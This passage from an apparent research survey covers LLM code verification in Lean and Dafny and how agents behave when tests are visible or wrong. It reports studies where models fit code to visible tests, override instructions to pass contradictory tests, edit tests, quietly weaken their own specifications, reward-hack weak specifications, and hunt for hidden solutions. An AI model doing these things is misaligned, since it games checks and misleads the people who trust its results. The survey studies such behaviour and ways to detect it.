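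Newer agents do far better. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 with tools for checking Lean code. The best result for both jobs rose from 1 problem to 59. They also found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and Thakur and colleagues accepted all of these findings.

Writing a specification that matched the reference was still harder than writing and proving code from one. Given a sound reference specification, the agents wrote and proved code for up to 92.3% of the problems, but Claude matched only 65 of 80 sound references (81%), even after trying three different prompts. Many of the specifications that didn't match were reasonable readings of an ambiguous description. Claude's were usually stricter than the reference, for instance because the reference did not specify a result for invalid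 inputs.

Comparing the first two prompts shows how extra context affects specification writing. One gave the agent only the description and basic instructions. The other added example calls, tests, a fixed format and guidelines on matters such as edge cases. Sosso and colleagues called a specification valid if it was a defensible reading of the description, even if it didn't match the reference. The table also includes gains and losses, which can be calculated from their count of problems solved with either prompt.

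| Agent's model | Valid with description only | Valid with added context | Problems gained | Problems lost | Matched the reference, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 | 157 | 11 | 1 | 59, then 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 136 | 140 | 14 | 10 | 49, then 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 121 | 123 | 19 | 17 | 34, then 42 |

Only Claude clearly wrote more valid specifications. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 in about one experiment in 160, but it could easily produce the other two splits. Claude had an advantage, because another instance of Claude had drafted the guidelines after studying Claude's first attempts at these problems. The agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's answers.

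The second prompt added everything at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the tests. It does show that current agents can read tests and still write good specifications when the prompt asks for them. GPT-4, by contrast, often left out postconditions when its prompt contained tests but didn't ask for a specification.

### Using tests to check a specification

A test pairs an input with its correct output. A good specification has to accept that pair and reject the same input with a wrong output. Ye and colleagues check both in Verina. One task is to remove the element at position k from an array, counting from 0. For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the correct result is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The postcondition has three parts, and a different wrong output tests each one.

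| Wrong output | Requirement that rejects it |
|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4] | The result is one element shorter than the input. |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | Elements before position k stay the same. |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | Elements after position k move one place to the left. |

If a model writes only the first requirement, its specification rejects [1, 2, 4] but accepts the other two wrong outputs. Testing the specification on the correct output alone would not expose this mistake, because even an empty postcondition accepts that output.

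Inputs can test a precondition in the same way. The correct precondition is that k is less than the length of the array, which is five. If a model instead requires k to be less than the length minus one, its precondition rejects the valid input k = 4. If it allows any k less than the length plus one, its precondition accepts the invalid input k = 5.

Tests can only sample the possible inputs, so a faulty specification can still pass. Verina's grading program first tries to prove that a model's specification is equivalent to the reference and falls back on tests if it can't. With 2025 models, these proofs succeeded for fewer than 4% of specifications. 51.0% of o4-mini's specifications and 41.6% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's passed the tests. Ye and colleagues read 20 of the specifications that had passed the tests without a proof and found all 20 correct, but with so small a sample the true error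 rate could still be above 10%.

A proof of equivalence can also miss faults that a test would catch. Sosso and colleagues point out that two specifications that no program could satisfy are logically equivalent, so CLEVER's method accepts them. Checking them against one correct input-output pair would expose the fault in both.

Bakšys and colleagues turned tests into small proofs for Dafny. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string reads the same backwards, and a test gives "aba" the answer true. Dafny first tries to prove that the postconditions hold for "aba" and true. If it fails, the specification may be wrong or too strict. A model then changes the answer to false, and Dafny tries to prove that the postconditions hold for this pair as well. If it succeeds, the specification accepts a wrong answer and is too weak. If it fails, the specification may still be too weak, because Dafny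 can fail to prove a true statement. A third proof can show that the specification rules out wrong answers for "aba", by showing that any answer other than true contradicts the postconditions, but Dafny often can't find this proof without help.

Such checks matter most when a model can revise its own specification. Bakšys and colleagues saw a model weaken its postconditions as it repaired one error after another. Weaker postconditions are easier to prove, and the verifier doesn't flag the change.

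Training can also reward a model for exploiting weak specifications that someone else wrote. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models on Dafny tasks and rewarded code that passed the verifier. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to satisfy weak specifications without solving the intended tasks. After Tan removed the tasks that could be exploited this way and let the models respond to the verifier's error messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain is smaller, but more of it probably reflects an ability to solve the intended tasks.

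*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) describes a workflow in which Claude Opus 5 or 5.5 drafts a specification of a published algorithm, and a person reviews and locks it. The lock also covers every definition the specification uses, because changing one could weaken the specification without altering its text. Claude then writes a Python version of the algorithm, and a program runs it on random inputs to check whether the outputs satisfy the postconditions. Claude begins the proof only after this test.

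The random tests can find overly strict postconditions and errors in the code. The human reviewer has to find postconditions that are too weak, because the outputs would satisfy those anyway. Wesselink and colleagues applied the workflow to 37 complex algorithms, mostly for graphs, and completed many of the proofs within hours or a few days.

### Training on verified programs and tests

Bakšys and colleagues used their checks in ATLAS, a system that turns programming-contest problems into verified Dafny programs for training other models. It produced about 2,700 programs, which they divided into 19,000 training examples. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, on these examples, then tested it on the same 178 problems, with the same signature-and-tests prompt, that Misu and colleagues had given GPT-4.

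| Model | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen after training | 39.0% | 65.8% |
| Trained without tests in the data | 32.6% | 59.6% |
| Trained without the specification checks | 36.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4, as Misu and colleagues reported | 33.1% | 53.4% |

The comparison with GPT-4 is unfair to the trained Qwen model. Bakšys and colleagues say they counted a Qwen program only if it passed the verifier and had a non-trivial specification, but GPT-4's 53.4% includes methods with no postcondition. Excluding those methods would lower GPT-4's score to 17% and widen the gap from 12 points to about 49, on a measure closer to the one used for Qwen.

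But GPT-4 did much better with worked examples in its prompt, verifying 64% of the problems and always writing a postcondition. The trained model's 65.8% is barely higher, and Bakšys and colleagues do not report how many of its postconditions were strong or exactly what they mean by "non-trivial". Their result does show that a model given a signature and tests can still write specifications if it has been trained to.

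Leaving the tests out of the training data lowered the score by 6.2 points, or about 11 problems. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a difference this large in nearly one experiment in four. The comparison is also weak evidence about adding tests to a prompt, because the prompts contained three tests in both cases. The model trained without tests may have scored lower only because it was less used to that format.

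### Proof hints and verifier feedback

A proof can fail even when the code is correct and the specification is strong, because the verifier does not infer an obvious fact. For example, Dafny may not infer that the first `a.Length` elements of an array `a` are the whole array. Adding the line `assert a[..] == a[..a.Length]` can be enough to complete the proof.

Banerjee and colleagues wrote eight general hints of this kind for DafnyPro, which lets a model pick the relevant ones after a failed attempt. They tested it on DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs that have code and a specification and lack only the proof annotations. The hints added 10.0 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Together with other improvements, they brought both models to about 86%. The hints don't describe the particular task, so the gain can't come from a clearer statement of what the code should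 do.

Banerjee and colleagues also report a 34-point gain from hints for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the whole system gained only 14 to 16 points there.

Stronger models have reduced the need for such hints. When DafnyBench appeared in 2024, Claude 3 Opus solved the most programs, 68%. A year later, in tests by Bursuc and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% without DafnyPro, and at least one of the models they tested solved 97%. In DafnyBench, 27% of the programs need no annotations.

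The 97% may be slightly too high. Banerjee and colleagues found that 70 of the 782 programs did not compile, because the benchmark's creators had damaged them while removing the original annotations. Adding annotations alone could therefore solve at most 91%. For the rest of the 97%, a model must also have changed the code, either to repair the damage or to make the proof easier. DafnyPro rejects any answer that changes the code.

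A plan for the particular program seems to help more than general advice about the order of work. In *P³*, Gemini 3 Pro solved 59.3% of the tasks with Lean tools and Verina's formal specifications. Advice to write the program before the proof raised this to 60.8%, about three more tasks. The model solved 72.0% when it planned the program and its proof together.

The best scores of 2026 come from systems that revise their work over many rounds of verifier feedback. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model with no special training for these tasks, try proof steps in Lean and revise them for up to 10,000 turns. If a run failed, a new one started from the saved work. The system completed 188 of Verina's 189 proofs when given the code and specification. On another benchmark, AlgoVeri, it received only the specifications and wrote both the code and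 the proof for all 77 tasks. Goedel-Code-Prover, an earlier model trained for this kind of proof, was given the code on both benchmarks and reached 68.8% on Verina and 62.3% on AlgoVeri.

The first run alone solved 89.4% of the Verina tasks and 85.7% of the AlgoVeri tasks. The average cost per task, including failed runs, was 6 cents for Verina and 9 cents for AlgoVeri. Both benchmarks supplied the specification, so the scores do not measure how well the system would write one. However, Ganguly and colleagues report that the system found a mistake in the specification for the last Verina task, proving the required statement false because a necessary precondition was missing.

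## Does code written with the tests in view also do the task that was described?

If a model could see the tests, passing them is weak evidence that its code does the described task. When hidden tests expose a fault, the code usually seems to be incomplete rather than deliberately fitted to the visible tests. But when a test contradicts the description, many models follow the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that GPT-5 followed the test on 76% of one set of such tasks, even though it was told to give priority to the description.

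### Three right answers and a wrong one

Suppose the description asks for a function that determines whether a year is a leap year, and the visible tests expect true for 2020, false for 2023 and true for 2024. A model might write a function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. This function passes all three tests but wrongly returns true for 1900, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. This is overfitting but not cheating, because the function is a real attempt at the task that uses too simple a rule.

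Another function could return true for 2020 and 2024 and false for every other year. It also passes, but only because it is written to fit the tests, with no attempt to do the task.

The first function fails a hidden test for 1900, while the second returns false and passes by luck. Only the second fails a hidden test for 2028. A failed hidden test proves that the code is wrong, but someone has to read the code to find out why.

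### How much of the gain survives on hidden tests

Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models 148 hard BigCodeBench tasks, with none, half or all of the tests used to judge their code in the prompt. In another version, the prompt included all the tests and an instruction not to use them to write the code. The table shows pass@1.

| Model | No tests | Half the tests | All the tests | All the tests, use forbidden |
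|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3% | 41.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 42.6% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4% | 39.5% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6% | 29.7% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5% | 29.1% | 37.2% | 37.8% |

Showing the model all the tests roughly doubled the scores, adding 25 points on average. Showing it half of them added 15 points, even though a program still had to pass the hidden half to count as correct. Code fitted only to the visible tests would rarely pass the hidden ones, so the model must get much of this gain from what it learns about the task. The other ten points are harder to interpret, because the remaining tests could either show the model more requirements or give it more answers to fit.

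Forbidding the models to use the tests made almost no difference to the scores, though three of the five did stay closer to the code they had written without tests. Telling a model to ignore a test it has already seen does not make that test a fair measure of its code again.

### Tests that contradict the description

Zhong and colleagues altered the tests of 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks so that correct code would fail. Claude Sonnet 4 made two versions of each task, one with a single expected value changed and one with an added test that contradicted an existing test. For example, one problem asks how many integers in a range are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct answer is two (12 and 18), but the altered test gives the answer as three. For the SWE-bench tasks, the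 researchers kept an altered test only if the developers' fix failed it.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit their work up to ten times. Their instructions were not to change the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test conflicted with the description. An agent that passed had therefore put passing the tests ahead of following its instructions.

On the SWE-bench tasks with one changed test value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the equivalent LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed 2.9% (three of 103). One reason may be that a contest problem usually specifies the right answer, while a short bug report often does not. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) examined 349 SWE-bench tasks altered in the same way. In 51, the changed test checked behavior that the description never specified,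 and in another 47 it checked something related but unstated. If the proportions in *ImpossibleBench* are similar, and GPT-5 passed every task of these two kinds, it still followed the test on about two-thirds of the tasks where the description was clear.

Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly been editing the tests, but some models still passed. Zhong and colleagues also tried other changes, all on the versions with contradictory tests.

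| Change | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several, SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

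The loose instructions for LiveCodeBench did not say what to do if a test was wrong, so a model that followed the test may have been guessing what the user wanted. Once the instructions covered that case, GPT-5 almost always handled it correctly. The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped the two OpenAI models. The option also slightly lowered scores on the unaltered tasks, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on tasks they could have solved.

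These rates show how often models followed the test instead of the description, not how often they tried to deceive anyone. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench* that a model given inconsistent tests can repair them and openly say so. That breaks an instruction not to edit tests, but many programmers would welcome it.

### How well hidden tests detect the problem

Deliberate fitting seems much rarer when the tests are sound. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The tests were sound for 145 problems, but for the other nine they rejected some valid answers or contradicted the description.

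Claude Code with Sonnet 4 wrote code fitted to particular tests for three of the 145 sound problems, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 for one, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro for none. Of the nine faulty problems, Claude Code did this for three, Codex for four and Gemini CLI for two. Nine problems are too few to give precise rates, but the difference is large. Claude Code also submitted 30 shortcuts on the sound problems, such as code that works for small inputs and returns a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues count these separately because they could be a best effort at a problem the model couldn't solve.

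The hidden tests exposed some of the fitted programs and shortcuts, but not all. Across the three agents, nine programs for the sound problems passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Two of these were fitted to the tests, three were shortcuts, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every visible and hidden test. Two more of its fitted programs failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden results would not have identified them.

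With only a few hidden tests, some incorrect programs will inevitably pass. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs will pass ten randomly chosen tests about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 60 tests, the chance falls to about 5%.

Asking another model to read the code worked better in this study. On the sound problems, GPT-5 caught every known case and raised one false alarm. But the researchers mostly checked programs that some method had already flagged, so they could have overlooked cases that every method missed. Reading also works less well on large projects. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models review transcripts of agents that had passed altered tests, the models caught 86% to 89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

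### Larger programs leave a larger gap

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 whole systems, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined those features without adding new requirements. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because each type of query worked alone but not in combination.

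The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs and weaker models. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000.

Zhao and colleagues call this difference a "reward hacking gap", but their own reading of the programs suggests that ordinary bugs are a better explanation. Deliberate fitting to the tests was rare, and far more programs had features that did not work together or edge cases that the agent had missed. Combining features is also harder than implementing them one by one, so a program that was not fitted to the tests but had ordinary bugs would show a gap too. Hiding some of the single-feature tests too would show how much of the gap comes from this extra difficulty.

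Showing the agents tests of combined features narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on a C compiler and barely changed it on several other tasks.

Choosing between programs by their scores on the visible tests can favor one that is fitted to those tests. In one run on the compiler task, an agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept a later version that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

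*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports a much higher rate of overfitting in a model that was still being trained. An automated review of Qwen-Turbo's attempts at software tasks flagged 30% of them for overfitting to visible tests, though that label is probably broader than the one in *EvilGenie*. The flagged attempts succeeded less often than average (51.6% compared with 60.0%), perhaps because the model tended to fit the tests when it was already having trouble with the task.

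The team then removed training tasks with unclear descriptions or mismatched tests, and monitored how the model reached its solutions. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved illegitimately fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The illegitimate solutions include several kinds of shortcut, not just overfitting to tests.

### What the newest models do

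Newer models still follow wrong tests. Biyani and Dvijotham found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so at a rate of 81% on altered SWE-bench tasks, close to the 76% that another study found for GPT-5. The two studies may have used different instructions, so the small rise is weak evidence that the newer model follows wrong tests more often.

A related behavior is looking for an existing solution instead of working one out. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, after removing the answers from the environment. Nearly every model tried to find them anyway, mostly on the harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, for which Gui recorded a suspicious action on only one task and considers it ordinary engineering. The study included no GPT models.

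In the software tasks in *CheatBench*, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 10% of tasks and Kimi K3 on 53%. But GPT-6 Sol took forbidden shortcuts in at least 90% of attempts in several other kinds of work, so a model's good behavior on one type of task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another. Phan and colleagues deliberately left out contradictory tests, and neither study measures how often the newest models fit their code to visible tests that are correct.

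### Tests that are wrong by accident

Wrong tests are common enough to matter outside experiments, especially when models write them. In *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025), 60% to 73% of model-written test cases were correct, depending on the model and benchmark. People also write wrong tests. The Qwen Team found tests in real projects that required the output to contain a spelling mistake.

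A wrong test can lead an agent to write faulty code even when the agent isn't trying to exploit the test. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes two cases in which a test had recorded a web application's display at the wrong moment, and an agent reproduced the faulty value as if it were a requirement. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

Models often fail to detect the conflict even when prompted to look for it. Biyani and Dvijotham gave GPT-5.6 Sol the description, the code and the altered tests, and took the majority of five verdicts. The majority verdict was "consistent" for 39.8% of the conflicting tasks.

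Their system, SpecGuard, has a model write a formal specification from the description and the existing code without seeing the tests. It then translates the tests separately and uses the proof language Lean to check whether the two conflict. In one task, a date function should always write the year with four digits, so the year 1 becomes "0001", but the altered test expects "001". The specification follows the description, so Lean can prove that no code satisfies both the specification and the test.

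With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly cleared only 8.1% of the conflicting tasks, but it reached no verdict on another 34.9%. It detected slightly fewer conflicts than the simple vote (57.0% compared with 60.2%) and raised more false alarms on unaltered tasks (6.0% compared with 2.3%). Its advantage is that when it fails to detect a conflict, it usually returns no verdict instead of clearing the task, and it provides a proof for most of its findings. A proof is reliable only if it translates the task faithfully, which 52 of 60 proofs did in a manual check.

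Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real cases of wrong tests from GitHub. SpecGuard identified nine, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve.

Current models can notice and report a wrong test. In a case from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), one test for a puzzle app contradicted an example in the specification, and a colleague wanted to release the app that night. Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the contradiction, refused to write code just to pass the test, and proposed correcting the one wrong value. The study still scored the case as a failure under its rules, and one case doesn't show how often the model would do the same.

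Better tests also help. Haeri (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had models write tests and then repair their code until it passed. Adding the specification to the test writer's prompt as a checklist of rules raised the share of correct programs by 38 percentage points for each of three Claude models. The number of tests stayed the same, but they caught more bugs and rejected correct code much less often.

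### Dividing tests into visible and hidden sets

Any test shown to the model can help it understand the task, but passing that test is then no longer independent evidence that it did. Hiding all the tests keeps them independent but leads to worse code, as in *ImpossibleBench*. Showing all of them leaves none to catch a program like the compiler in *SpecBench* that was fitted to the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden ones.

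Showing the model some of the tests and hiding the rest can help show whether its code does the described task or only passes the tests it saw, provided that the hidden tests check only what the description and visible tests require. Otherwise, the code may fail just because the model didn't guess a name or an output format.

The hidden tests also have to stay hidden while the agent works. *Rebuild Dossier* notes that a failed hidden test can print the exact text it expected, which reveals the answer if the agent sees the message. Even if the agent learns only that a test failed, it can keep trying until the test passes, so code repaired this way needs new tests for its final check.

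In the leap-year example, adding 1900 to the visible tests would make the model more likely to handle century years correctly, but passing that test would no longer show that the model had learned the rule. A hidden test for 2100 could show this, and a hidden test for 2000 would check the exception for years divisible by 400.
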